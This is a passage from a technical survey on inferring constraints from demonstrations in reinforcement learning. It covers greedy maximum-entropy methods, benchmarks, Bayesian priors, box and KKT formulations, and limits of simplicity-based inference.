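The second step must count each trip through a cell only once, because forbidding the cell would remove the trip only once. The standard maximum entropy algorithm computes the expected number of visits to a state, so a trip that passes through the same cell three times counts three times. Scobee and Sastry's version moves forward through time and records, for each state, what share of the trips arriving there have already used each feature. It adds a trip to a feature's total only the first time the trip uses that feature.

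In the route graph, 89.9% of a free traveller's trips use y, 65.7% use x, 24.2% use z and 1.2% use w, so the algorithm picks y first. It never evaluates {x, z} as a pair.

Choosing greedily can miss the best combination. Suppose junctions p and q each lie on 40% of trips, with no trip using both, and junction m lies on 42% of trips, half of which use p and half q. The algorithm picks m first because it removes the most trips. Adding p then removes only 19% more, for a total of 61%, while p and q together would have removed 80%.

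The loss has a limit, which Scobee and Sastry take from the problem of covering as many elements as possible with a fixed number of sets. Suppose the best $i$ constraints remove a probability $M$. At any stage, those $i$ constraints together would remove at least the gap between $M$ and what the algorithm has removed so far, so one of them must remove at least $1/i$ of that gap. The algorithm's next choice does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most $1-1/i$ of the gap, and after $i$ steps the probability removed is at least

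$$\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac1i\big)^i\Big)\,M .$$

This is 75% of the best possible for two constraints and never less than 63%. In the example, the algorithm reached 76%.

The bound applies to the probability removed, and the likelihood can fall much further short of its best value. If the best pair of constraints removes 99% of a free expert's trips, 1% remain. An algorithm that removes only three quarters as much leaves almost 26%, which makes each demonstration about 26 times less likely than under the best pair. The bound also doesn't establish whether the chosen constraints are the true ones.

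### When to stop

Scobee and Sastry avoid a stopping rule based on the probability of the whole record, because that probability depends on the number of demonstrations. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of trips $P_C$ is from the recorded one $P_{\mathcal D}$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathcal D}\,\|\,P_C) = \sum_\xi P_{\mathcal D}(\xi)\,\ln\frac{P_{\mathcal D}(\xi)}{P_C(\xi)} .$$

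The algorithm stops when the next constraint would reduce this divergence by no more than a threshold, for which they choose 0.1.

The threshold sets how large a share of the expected trips a new constraint must remove. If a constraint removes a share $s$ of the trips expected before it is added, the predicted probability of every recorded trip rises by a factor of $1/(1-s)$, and the divergence falls by $-\ln(1-s)$. With a threshold of 0.1, a constraint is therefore accepted exactly when it removes more than 9.5% of the expected trips.

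Once y is forbidden, 11.9% of the remaining trips would use w. The algorithm therefore forbids w as well, even after a single S–d–G trip, although a traveller free to use w would avoid it on most trips. The rule does not depend on how many trips the learner has seen, but more demonstrations still help because one trip through w would rule out the ban.

For the same reason, the method requires that the demonstrator never break a constraint. If the traveller took S–x–y–G once and S–d–G on the other 99 trips, the algorithm could no longer forbid x or y. It would forbid only z and predict S–d–G on 12% of trips. Scobee and Sastry name this requirement as a limitation.

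### A grid and an obstacle on the floor

They first tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent moved from the bottom left corner to the bottom right in any of eight directions and preferred short paths. Some cells also produced one of two features, labelled green and blue. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints of all three kinds, first a forbidden feature, then an action, then states.

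The method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That action leads away from the goal, so an agent would rarely choose it even if it were allowed, and its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising.

Scobee and Sastry also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten random draws for each setting. Lowering the threshold produced more false constraints, and adding demonstrations produced fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions closely matched the demonstrations, but many of the inferred constraints were false. A close fit to a few demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that the constraints are right.

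The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into squares one foot wide. They learned the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so they largely avoided the problem of an unknown reward.

The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three that were free. It missed squares because, once it had forbidden some of the obstacle, few expected paths reached the rest, and forbidding those squares would have ruled out too few paths to meet the stopping threshold. A lower threshold would add the missed squares, but it would probably add more free squares too.

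### From lists of states to neural networks

The greedy algorithm needs a finite list of candidates and a known model of the dynamics. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, removed both requirements. They replace the list with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, whose output is near 1 for permitted state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. A trajectory's value $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of the values along it. With this product in place of the yes-or-no test for forbidden trajectories, the average log-likelihood has the gradient

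$$\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{agent}}\big[\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\big],$$

where the agent is trained to maximise the reward under the current constraint. Each update raises $\zeta$ where the expert goes more often than the agent and lowers it where the agent goes more often. The method then retrains the agent under the new constraint and repeats. Retraining is slow, so several updates reuse the old agent's trajectories, weighted to allow for the change in $\zeta$, until the old and new policies may differ too much.

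A flexible network can fit a limited record by forbidding almost everything else. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues add a regulariser to the objective,

$$-\delta\sum_{\tau}\big|1-\zeta(\tau)\big|, \qquad 0\le\delta<1,$$

where the sum runs over the demonstrations and the agent's own trajectories. They intend it to select the smallest number of constraints that explains the data. The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues prints the term with a plus sign, which would reward larger constraints.

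The regulariser measures how much of the behaviour in the two samples the network forbids, not how many states it forbids, so forbidding a state that neither the expert nor the agent visits adds no penalty. In the route graph, once the agent has learned to avoid y, it stops visiting x and z as well. From then on, neither the likelihood nor the regulariser directly changes the network's values for x and z.

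The regulariser is also weak where the agent does go. Suppose a share $p$ of the agent's trips uses w and the expert never does. If the regulariser is an average over trips, as in the survey, the slope of the objective with respect to $\zeta(w)$ is at most

$$p\left(\delta-\frac{1}{\zeta(w)}\right).$$

This is negative because $\delta$ is below 1 and $1/\zeta(w)$ is at least 1. Training therefore keeps lowering $\zeta(w)$ towards 0, and the regulariser only slows the decrease. A sum over many trips would have a larger effect, and nearby states share parameters in a real network, so the result could differ in practice. But the formula alone does not guarantee a small constraint.

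### The 2022 benchmark

In their 2022 benchmark, Liu and colleagues state the goal of ICRL as recovering "the minimum constraint set that best explains the expert data". Keeping the set small can conflict with explaining the data well. In the route graph, {y, w} is the smallest set that gives the highest likelihood, while {y} is the smallest that makes a perfect optimiser take S–d–G. Choosing between them requires deciding how much the likelihood must rise to justify forbidding another state.

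Earlier papers had mostly tested their methods on their own environments, whereas the benchmark offered seven shared tasks. Five involve simulated robots with a limit on their position. For example, a half-cheetah can run backwards more easily than forwards but must not go more than 3 units behind the origin. The other two use recordings of German motorway traffic, split into 3,041 scenarios. A simulated car must stay below 40 m/s in one task and keep at least 20 m from other vehicles in the other. The surrounding traffic comes from the recordings, but the expert is an agent trained with the true constraint.

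Liu and colleagues chose limits that an agent maximising reward alone would tend to break. This makes the tasks useful for comparing methods, but it also means they test constraints that change behaviour, which are the easiest kind to infer. The team rejected speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s because many cars in the recordings were already going faster at the start.

The benchmark compared four methods. The adversarial baseline turns the constraint into a reward penalty. The classifier method separates the expert's behaviour from the agent's without the maximum entropy model. The maximum entropy method is by Anwar and colleagues. The variational method learns a distribution over constraints. The table gives the share of test runs in which the agent broke the true constraint.

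| Task | Adversarial | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Motorway speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Motorway distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

No method was best in every environment, and a low violation rate does not show that a method found the right constraint. With the adversarial method, the walker never broke its limit, but it earned a reward of only 28, compared with 127 with the maximum entropy method. On the motorway, the adversarial method had the lowest violation rates and by far the lowest rewards, because its car often drove off the road.

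Liu and colleagues also added random actions to the half-cheetah expert, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the constraint. The learned agents violated the constraint more as the share of bad demonstrations rose. The maximum entropy method performed best, but its performance also fell sharply at 80%. A network can give a place an intermediate value when only some demonstrations visit it, whereas Scobee and Sastry's algorithm must allow any place that appears even once.

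The most direct test of size used four 7-by-7 grids, where Liu and colleagues could compare each inferred constraint set with the true one. Most methods matched the expert's behaviour well, but the inferred sets differed greatly from the true ones and were usually larger. This was true even for the maximum entropy and variational methods, which include a term to keep the constraint set small. Liu and colleagues conclude that these terms have a limited effect.

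### Learning from fixed data

All four methods require the agent to act in the environment during training. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) uses only recorded data. Its method, ICSDICE, estimates "superior distributions", which describe behaviour that would earn more reward than the expert's, and infers the constraint from them. This applies the idea of better trajectories to distributions of behaviour. Quan and colleagues also encourage sparsity, meaning that few places carry a cost, because they want the constraint to transfer to new settings.

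The fixed data must still cover places the expert avoided. Zhang and colleagues point out that ICSDICE uses a second dataset from policies that may have broken the constraint, and that collecting such data can be dangerous. Their own method simulates better trajectories and needs only the expert's demonstrations.

They compared the two methods in four mazes, scoring each by the area where the inferred and true unsafe regions overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE averaged 0.425.

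These scores measure how well each method places the constraint, but they are little help in judging whether it gets the size right. Zhang and colleagues marked the highest-scoring 15% of positions as unsafe for every method, to allow for differences in scale, so all the inferred regions were about the same size. Their training objective is also biased towards larger regions. A better trajectory may break the constraint only once, but the objective raises the average inferred cost along the whole trajectory. They justify this by reporting that, in their tests, a large share of the states on such trajectories were unsafe.

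On five simulated robot tasks, their method reduced violations by between 34.6% and 96.8% compared with ICSDICE. In one task with a four-legged robot, the average number of violating steps in a run of 1,000 fell from 87.5 to 2.8, while the reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130. Both methods had the same 50,000 recorded expert steps, and ICSDICE had another 200,000 from other policies. ICSDICE's results varied widely between random seeds. These counts are not comparable with the 2022 percentages, which give the share of runs with any violation. The lower counts show progress on avoiding violations, but a method can avoid violations without recovering a constraint of the right size.

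### Whether the smallest set is the right choice

The main argument for choosing a small constraint is that it leaves the agent free to do more. The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates this with a grid in which the expert takes a detour. A blocked row in the middle explains the detour, while blocked rows at the top and bottom would have had little effect on the expert's path. A learner that prefers small constraint sets therefore infers that only the middle row is blocked.

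But a row that had little effect on the expert may still be dangerous, and missing a hazard usually costs more than adding a needless ban. Suppose junction d closes and the learner must decide whether to use w. Let $q$ be the probability that w is forbidden, $H$ the cost of using it if it is, and $B$ the cost of avoiding it if it is not. Using w is the better choice only if

$$qH < (1-q)B, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q < \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

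If the harm is 99 times as bad as the needless ban, the learner should use w only if $q$ is below 1%. The size penalty doesn't depend on $H$ or $B$, so with a penalty of 1 per state, the learner would allow w after seven trips whether w might be a muddy path or a minefield.

For this reason, some methods are designed to infer more restrictive constraints. The survey describes a confidence-aware approach from 2024 in which the user chooses a confidence level and the method aims for a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as restrictive as the true one. However, an agent that treats too much as forbidden may have no permitted option left when conditions change.

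Even if the aim is to leave the agent free, counting forbidden states is a poor way to measure its freedom. Forbidding the only bridge between two halves of a city can restrict the agent far more than forbidding ten dead-end streets. A better measure would be how much reward the agent loses on the tasks it is likely to face, which requires knowing something about those tasks.

The count also depends on how the environment is described. Scobee and Sastry define a constraint's size as the number of individual states, actions and features it contains, so a ban on wet floors counts as one however many wet cells the building has. Suppose the map of the route graph labels x and z as the old town. A ban on the old town then has size 1, the same as a ban on y. If the map also divides y into two lanes, one for traffic from x and one for traffic from z, a ban on y has size 2 and a ban on the old town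 becomes the smallest explanation, even though the roads, the costs and the traveller's trips haven't changed.

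## Priors and restricted families of constraints

A size penalty returns one forbidden set and discards the rest, even those that fit almost as well. Bayesian constraint inference keeps every set and gives each a probability. The learner starts with a prior $P(F)$, which says how plausible each forbidden set $F$ is before any demonstrations, and multiplies it by the likelihood:

$$P(F\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;P(\mathcal D\mid F)\,P(F).$$

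Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior.

In the route graph, a perfect optimiser always takes S–d–G under the ten sets that fit and never under the other six. The update therefore eliminates those six sets and rescales the probabilities of the remaining ten. If all the sets were equally probable beforehand, the probability that a junction is forbidden is now the share of the ten sets that contain it, which is 0.80 for y and 0.60 for x.

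A prior that makes bans rare might instead give each unvisited junction an independent 0.1 probability of being forbidden. The traveller's detour has two possible explanations. Either y is forbidden, with prior probability 0.1, or y is open and x and z are both forbidden, with prior probability $0.9\times0.1^2=0.009$. These sum to 0.109, so the posterior probability that y is forbidden is $0.1/0.109=0.92$.

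| Prior chance for each junction | Posterior for y | Posterior for x, and for z | Posterior for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The first row is the uniform prior, because each junction is in half of all possible sets. Using that prior in a city with a thousand junctions means expecting about 500 bans, even though it sounds neutral.

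The probability for w stays equal to its prior, and more trips by a perfect optimiser would not change any number in the table. The probability for x differs from its prior but still depends heavily on it. Repeating the inference with several priors can reveal such cases. If a probability still changes with the prior however long the record grows, it comes mostly from the assumed prior.

If each state is forbidden independently with prior probability $p$, each forbidden state lowers a set's log prior probability by $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. A size penalty of 1 per state is therefore equivalent to $p = 0.27$, and a penalty of 2.2 to $p = 0.1$. The set with the best penalised score is the most probable set. For $p = 0.1$ this is {y}, which has a probability of only 67%.

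A noisy traveller does provide evidence about w. With $\beta=1$, the probability that w is forbidden rises from a prior of 10% to 23% after eight trips along S–d–G and to 70% after 24.

### Sampling from the posterior

Nobody can list all the forbidden sets of a large environment, so learners estimate the posterior from a random sample of sets. The usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which in its simplest form works like this:

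1. Start from a set that fits the demonstrations.
2. Pick a state at random and propose switching it from allowed to forbidden, or back.
3. Divide the new set's likelihood times prior by the old set's. If the ratio is at least 1, accept the change. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio.
4. Record the current set and return to step 2.

In the long run, the share of recorded sets that contain a state approaches the posterior probability that the state is constrained. Step 3 takes the most computation, because calculating the likelihood usually means solving the planning problem again for the proposed set.

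A short run can make a constraint look more certain than it is. Suppose the sampler is at {y} in the route graph, with a prior of 0.01 and a perfect expert. It can't remove y, since that would open a better route. To reach {x, z}, it must first add x and z, and it accepts each proposed addition with probability 1/99. If the run ends before it reaches {x, z}, every sample will contain y, and the estimated probability that y is forbidden will be 1.

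In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) infer a posterior over constraints, whereas earlier methods returned a single estimate. Their method can use incomplete trajectories and unconnected state-action pairs, and it allows for suboptimal experts and random transitions. A noisy-expert model makes it possible in principle to learn from incomplete data, because it gives each action a probability and the learner can multiply the probabilities of whichever actions it has seen. Papadimitriou and colleagues report more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods produced. A hierarchical version saves computation by inferring constraints separately in parts of the environment and then combining them.

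In 2020, Park and colleagues used a Bayesian model that splits a demonstration into subtasks, each with its own goal and constraints. Its prior lets the number of subtasks grow with the complexity of the demonstration. The model suits rules that hold only for a while, such as keeping a cup upright until someone has emptied it. But subtasks also add another way to explain a detour. The trip S–d–G could be two subtasks, one to d and one from d to G, with nothing forbidden.

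*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) requires more input from the user, who ranks groups of demonstrations. Under the standard choice model for such rankings, the user is more likely to pick the better option as the gap in reward grows. The paper extends this model with margins, which record how much better one group is than another and so indicate how serious each violation is.

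### Boxes and other shapes

A prior can also give a set zero probability. Restricting the learner to a family of shapes does this to every set outside the family, and can make an otherwise hopeless inference easy.

Suppose a robot may stop anywhere along a 10 m wall except in one continuous stretch. Demonstrations establish that stopping at 1 m and 2 m is forbidden and stopping at 3 m is allowed. The forbidden stretch must include everything between 1 m and 2 m, so those positions are guaranteed unsafe. It cannot extend beyond 3 m without including 3 m, so everything beyond 3 m is guaranteed safe. Without the restriction to one continuous stretch, the demonstrations would determine the safety of only the three points.

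If there is a second forbidden stretch between 5 m and 6 m, the guarantee beyond 3 m is false. A learner that allows for two stretches avoids this mistake, but it loses nearly all its other conclusions. The stops at 1 m and 2 m could belong to different stretches, so each point between them could be either allowed or forbidden.

Chou and colleagues (2019) prove the general version. They build the forbidden set from simple shapes, such as axis-aligned boxes. If the number of shapes is right or too large, and the assumptions about the expert hold, the guaranteed safe and unsafe sets are correct. If the number is too small, either set can be wrong, although every box the method finds still overlaps the true forbidden set.

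When the number of boxes is unknown, the method adds boxes until some arrangement fits the data, which gives only a lower limit on the number. In the wall example, a single stretch fits, so the method would never add a second. Chou and colleagues point out that no data can supply a reliable upper limit, because the demonstrations may provide no information about part of the constraint. If the user supplies a generous upper limit, the guarantees are correct but cover fewer states.

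The restriction makes high-dimensional constraints manageable. In one experiment, a robot arm had to keep its hand within limits on three position coordinates and three angles. A box describes these limits with 12 numbers, whereas a grid with ten cells per dimension would have a million cells. The method recovered the true sets almost exactly from seven optimal demonstrations. It also recovered limits on three angular velocities of a simulated quadrotor from two demonstrations.

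Restricting the family of constraints mattered most in a task where a simulated arm pushes a block whose centre must stay out of a rectangular region. The arm controls the block only indirectly, so the learner can't vary a short piece of a demonstration and keep the rest. It has to use long trajectories that do better than the demonstration, and these give it little information about where the violation happens. Chou and colleagues call the problem "very ill-posed" when the constraint's shape is unknown. Given two demonstrations and the assumption that the region is a box, the method was correct about every state it classified as guaranteed safe or unsafe.

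These experiments used demonstrations chosen to be informative, and the pushing task also used the right family of constraints. Two other tests show what happens when the family is wrong. For a U-shaped obstacle, which takes three boxes, the method first used two and marked too much as unsafe. The error disappeared once a later demonstration forced it to add the third. No finite number of boxes can describe a diagonal obstacle exactly. The method used three boxes after one demonstration and six after four, and recovered the obstacle well but not perfectly.

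In both tests, the data eventually contradicted the small family. A wrong family is more dangerous when it fits the data. If the unsafe region in the pushing task were L-shaped and no demonstration entered the notch, a single box would fit and would mark the notch as unsafe. That error would only make the robot too careful, but the method could also list a separate hazard beyond the demonstrations as guaranteed safe.

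### Solving the optimality conditions

The conditions that a local optimum must satisfy become much more informative when the learner also knows the form of the constraint. Consider a driver who would like to travel at 30 m/s, loses $(v-30)^2$ by driving at speed $v$, and obeys an unknown limit $v\le\theta$. At a local optimum,

$$2(v-30)+\lambda=0,\qquad \lambda\ge0,\qquad \lambda\,(v-\theta)=0 .$$

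If she drives at 25 m/s, the multiplier $\lambda$ must be 10, and because it isn't zero, the limit must be exactly 25 m/s. If she drives at 30 m/s, the multiplier is zero and any limit of 30 m/s or more fits.

The last condition requires the multiplier to be zero or the constraint to be active. Variables that are 0 or 1 can encode this choice, which makes the whole problem an integer program. Chou and colleagues (2020) use such a program for unions of boxes and some more general shapes. In one test, a simulated robot bartender had to learn 15 limits, including the edges of the bar, the permitted tilt of the glass and the space around the customer, from five human demonstrations. The program took 17.2 seconds to solve.

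Restricting constraints to a single family can rule out explanations that are consistent with the demonstrations being optimal. In one two-dimensional example, two separate lines of zero thickness would together explain both bends in the demonstrations, but neither line would be enough alone. The family allows only one box, so that box must account for both bends, which determines it completely.

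The family excludes constraints of any other form, as well as other reasons for the same behaviour. If the driver keeps to 25 m/s to save fuel, and the learner's reward leaves fuel out, the program will still return a limit of exactly 25 m/s, and the user gets no warning because the equations hold perfectly.

Chou and colleagues also restrict the family of rewards, which lets the learner solve for an uncertain reward together with the constraint. They found that the number of unknowns matters less than the behaviour those unknowns allow. One family had two unknown weights on squared movement, which could be negative. A negative weight describes an expert who wants a long path, and such an expert would produce the same demonstrations with no obstacle, so the learner could not guarantee anything about any state. Another family had 20 unknown weights, but the learner recovered the obstacle exactly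 because all the weights were positive and so every member of the family penalised movement.

### Smooth functions and rules about time

A Gaussian process is a prior over smooth functions. It treats a function's values at nearby points as correlated, and a length scale sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. In 2022, Chou, Wang and Berenson used a Gaussian process to represent a constraint without assuming its shape. Their method solves the optimality conditions to find where the demonstrations touch the constraint boundary, fits the Gaussian process to those points, and lets a planner keep the probability of a violation below a chosen level.

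With a common choice of correlation function, an exact measurement removes 37% of the variance one length scale away and about 0.01% three length scales away. Far from the demonstrations, the process reverts to its prior, as the posterior for w does. Abrupt changes are very improbable under this family, so the planner may be confident that the space between two places the expert visited is clear, even if the true constraint includes a thin cable there. Zhang and colleagues add that these methods scale poorly with the amount of data and require known dynamics.

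Some rules restrict when an agent can do something rather than where it can go. For example, a robot may be forbidden to cross a spot until a traffic light turns green. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) infers such rules as formulas of temporal logic. Each formula combines simple comparisons, such as "speed is below 2", with words like "always", "eventually", "next" and "until".

ILCL alternates between two steps. First, a genetic algorithm searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that the policies found so far violate as often as possible. It creates new formulas by swapping parts between old ones or changing them at random, and it penalizes each formula by an amount that grows with the square of its length. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to maximize reward while obeying the formula. In four simulated tasks, ILCL had the lowest violation scores of the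 methods compared. Cho and colleagues also transferred one learned rule to a real robot inserting a peg into a shallow hole.

Each comparison involves only one coordinate, so no formula can exactly express a limit on the sum of two speeds, just as no set of boxes can exactly represent a diagonal obstacle. The search also gives a formula a score of zero if any demonstration violates it, so one mistaken demonstration can eliminate the true rule and leave a false one that happens to fit.

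A richer family of constraints also allows more explanations of the same behaviour. Suppose the state in the route graph records the traveller's current junction. "Always avoid y" and "eventually visit d" are equally short. The demonstration satisfies both, and both rule out the two better routes, so ILCL's score is no reason to prefer either. But they have different consequences if roadworks close d. A traveller who must avoid y can still go through w, while one who must visit d has no permitted route.

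### Counterfactual KKT

Zhang and colleagues represent the constraint with a neural network, which assumes very little about its shape, and get their restrictions from elsewhere. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for a local optimum. The network's output $\hat c$ is negative for allowed states, positive for forbidden ones and zero at the boundary. For each recorded step of the expert, training tries to reduce

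$$\|\nabla L\|^2 \;+\; 10\max(\hat c,0)^2 \;+\; 0.01\,(\lambda\hat c)^2 \;+\; 0.1\,|\hat c| .$$

Here $L$ combines the reward, the constraint and the dynamics, which a second network has learned from the demonstrations. The first term is small when no small change would benefit the expert. The second penalises constraints that forbid states the expert visited. The third is small when the multiplier is zero or the constraint is active.

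The last term pulls the boundary towards the demonstrations, so it favours tight constraints, the opposite of a size penalty. If a driver travels at 30 m/s because she likes that speed, and the limit is 50 m/s, the term favours an inferred limit close to 30 m/s, even though nothing in her behaviour supports that choice.

These terms apply only to permitted behaviour, so the method adds its simulated better trajectories as examples of forbidden behaviour. It produces them as follows:

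1. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration.
2. Add random changes to the controls, and use the learned dynamics to predict 64 alternative trajectories.
3. Add up each one's reward over the stretch, plus an estimate of what the expert could still earn from its final state.
4. Keep the alternatives that beat the expert's own controls, and train the network to give them a positive average output.

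The estimate of future reward in step 3 matters because a car can gain reward for a second by heading into a dead end. With this estimate included, the reasoning is sound for a globally optimal expert. If an alternative stretch broke no rule, the expert could have earned more than the demonstration did by following that stretch and then continuing as well as possible. The proof needs the dynamics and the estimate to be exact. In practice, the method learns both from demonstrations, so they are least reliable in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

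Zhang and colleagues checked the kept alternatives against the true constraints of five simulated robot tasks. In every task, at least 92% of the alternatives violated the true constraint. For the half-cheetah, none broke the position limit on the first step but 83% did by the last, which means that much shorter stretches would have missed the constraint.

The main comparison was with ICSDICE, the method that learns from fixed data, and SMODICE, an imitation method whose scores were converted into a constraint. The table gives the average number of steps that violated the constraint in a 1,000-step run.

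| Task | Forbidden behaviour | SMODICE | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed above 0.5 | 86.8 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Total speed of four joints above 1 | 124.2 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot angle beyond 0.3 | 82.9 | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Position behind −3 | 313.1 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed above 1 | 37.6 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

SMODICE had fewer violations on the walker but earned much less reward. A third baseline, IQ-Learn, which imitates the expert without inferring a constraint, earned very little reward in several of the tasks. In four mazes, agents that planned with the constraint from Counterfactual KKT spent 4% to 9% of their time in forbidden space, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. An agent that planned with the true map still spent up to 6% of its time there because its controller cut across corners.

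The constraint learner saw only safe demonstrations. But the experiments trained the final policies in the robot tasks with the same 200,000 extra steps as ICSDICE, and those steps came from policies that may have broken the constraint. So the tests don't show a complete system that learns from safe data alone.

Separate tests of the two parts show how much each contributes. The table gives the share of those extra steps that each version permits.

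| Task | True constraint | Imagined trajectories only | Optimality terms only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joints | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| Half-cheetah | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

When trained only on the imagined trajectories, the network ranked states well but forbade everything. With only the optimality terms, it usually allowed too much, and in four of the five tasks it ranked unseen states little better than chance, or worse. With both, it came much closer to the true constraint, but it still permitted less than that constraint in all five tasks, and only about half as much for the hopper. The position of the boundary therefore depends on how the designer weights the two training terms, and Zhang and colleagues list the need to tune those weights as a limitation.

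The method also depends on the reward. When a network trained on reward values replaced the true formula, violations on the half-cheetah rose to 133.5 per run. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well reduced them to 51.1, but this isn't possible when the reward, and therefore its slope, is unknown.

In a simpler version, the user supplies the form of the constraint and the learner has to find one number from a single trajectory. An integer program estimated the limit at −2.98 for the half-cheetah and −2.05 for the ant, when the true value was −3 for both. Given the same family and additional data, ICSDICE estimated −1.23 for the half-cheetah and −3.99 for the ant. The family alone did not determine the answer, because each method chooses within it differently. The −3.99 estimate is the most dangerous error, since it would let the ant go almost a full unit past the real limit.

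### Planning with several possible constraints

A planner can weigh possible constraints by their probability instead of committing to one. Suppose the new road from x to G opens, so that S–x–G costs 2, while S–d–G costs 5 and is certainly allowed. With a prior of 0.1 per junction, x is forbidden with probability 0.17. The new road saves 3, so on average it is worth taking if a violation costs less than about 17. Under the uniform prior, the probability is 0.60 and the threshold is 5. If the violation carries a fine of 10, the first prior favours the new road and the uniform prior favours S–d–G. No further trip along S–d–G would show which is right.

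Planners can also limit the probability of a violation. With the prior of 0.1, the most common rules give these routes:

| Planning rule | New road open | No new road, d closed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the most probable set, {y} | S–x–G | S–w–G |
| At most a 20% chance of a violation | S–x–G | S–w–G |
| At most a 5% chance of a violation | S–d–G | None |
| Use only guaranteed safe states | S–d–G | None |

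The planner needs the probabilities of whole sets for this. If it stores only a probability for each junction and treats the junctions as independent, it will calculate a 93% chance that S–x–y–G breaks the rule, although every set that fits forbids that route.

Chou and colleagues describe two ways to use guaranteed safe and unsafe states in a planner. The learner can extract boxes of guaranteed states in advance, which makes later checks fast, or the planner can query individual states as it searches, and the solver labels each one "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". In the bartender task, each query took 12 to 16 seconds. A 2020 method by the same group handles cases where too few states are guaranteed safe. It maintains a belief over the possible constraints, balances the quality of a plan against the chance of violating them, and replans when the robot learns more during execution.

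*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lets the user choose a confidence level, and the route graph shows how many junctions the user may have to forbid to reach it. With a prior of 0.1, forbidding y alone covers the true set with a probability of 67%, and forbidding x, y and z covers it with 90%. A user who asks for 95% has to forbid every junction that the traveller did not visit. The method can also report that there are too few demonstrations for the chosen level. More trips may then help if the expert is noisy, but repeating the same trip never helps if the expert is perfect.

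In 2024, Xu and Liu proposed an uncertainty-aware method that separates two kinds of uncertainty besides doubt about the rule, namely randomness in the environment and gaps in the learner's knowledge. It accounts for the randomness by using the whole distribution of future costs, not just the average, so that a small chance of a very high cost counts, and it addresses the gaps by generating extra training data. Neither step can distinguish {y} from {x, z}, because generated data that agree with the demonstrations agree with both. Zhang and colleagues point out that the uncertainty-aware and confidence-aware methods still require the learner to act in the environment during training.

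### Why simplicity is not enough

In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann proved a result that gives reason to doubt that a good enough measure of simplicity would make these choices unnecessary. They consider an observer who knows an agent's complete policy $\pi$ and wants to separate what the agent wants from how it plans. A planner $p$ is any rule that turns a reward $R$ into a policy, so the pair $(p,R)$ explains the agent if $p(R)=\pi$.

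Three absurd pairings of a reward with a decision rule can each explain any agent's behaviour. The agent may be perfectly rational and want exactly the actions it takes. It may be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst action by its own standards, and hate the actions it takes. Or it may want nothing and act from habit. The first two pairings have opposite rewards, so a robot that tried to help the agent but used the wrong reward would do the opposite of what it should.

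To measure simplicity, let $K$ be the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any pair that explains the agent is enough to compute its policy, by running the planner on the reward, so

$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+a$$

for a small constant $a$. In the other direction, a few extra lines of code turn a program for the policy into any of the absurd pairs, so each of them has a complexity of at most $K(\pi)+b$. Each absurd pair is therefore at most $a+b$ longer than the simplest pair that exists. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the pair people would accept as correct is considerably more complex, because it has to say which actions are mistakes and the policy alone does not.

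The theorem shows only that the absurd pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest one. Perhaps the shortest program for human behaviour contains human goals and human planning, in which case the sensible pair could be the simplest by a few lines. But the margin would depend on the programming language, and observing more behaviour would not increase it, since all the pairs predict the same behaviour.

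Most researchers avoid the problem by restricting the planner. They assume a perfect optimiser or a noisy expert with a known $\beta$, which excludes habit and anti-rationality from the start. Another option is to watch people in tasks where their goals are obvious, work out how they plan, and assume that they plan the same way elsewhere. These assumptions are reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they go beyond the behaviour and its simplicity.

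Part of the argument carries over to constraints even when the reward is known and the expert plans perfectly. Suppose the environment and the reward are given, and some constraint $F$ makes the expert's policy the only optimal one. A short program can then compute the policy from $F$ by planning. Another short program can turn the policy into the constraint $F_\pi$, which forbids everything the expert does not do. It follows that

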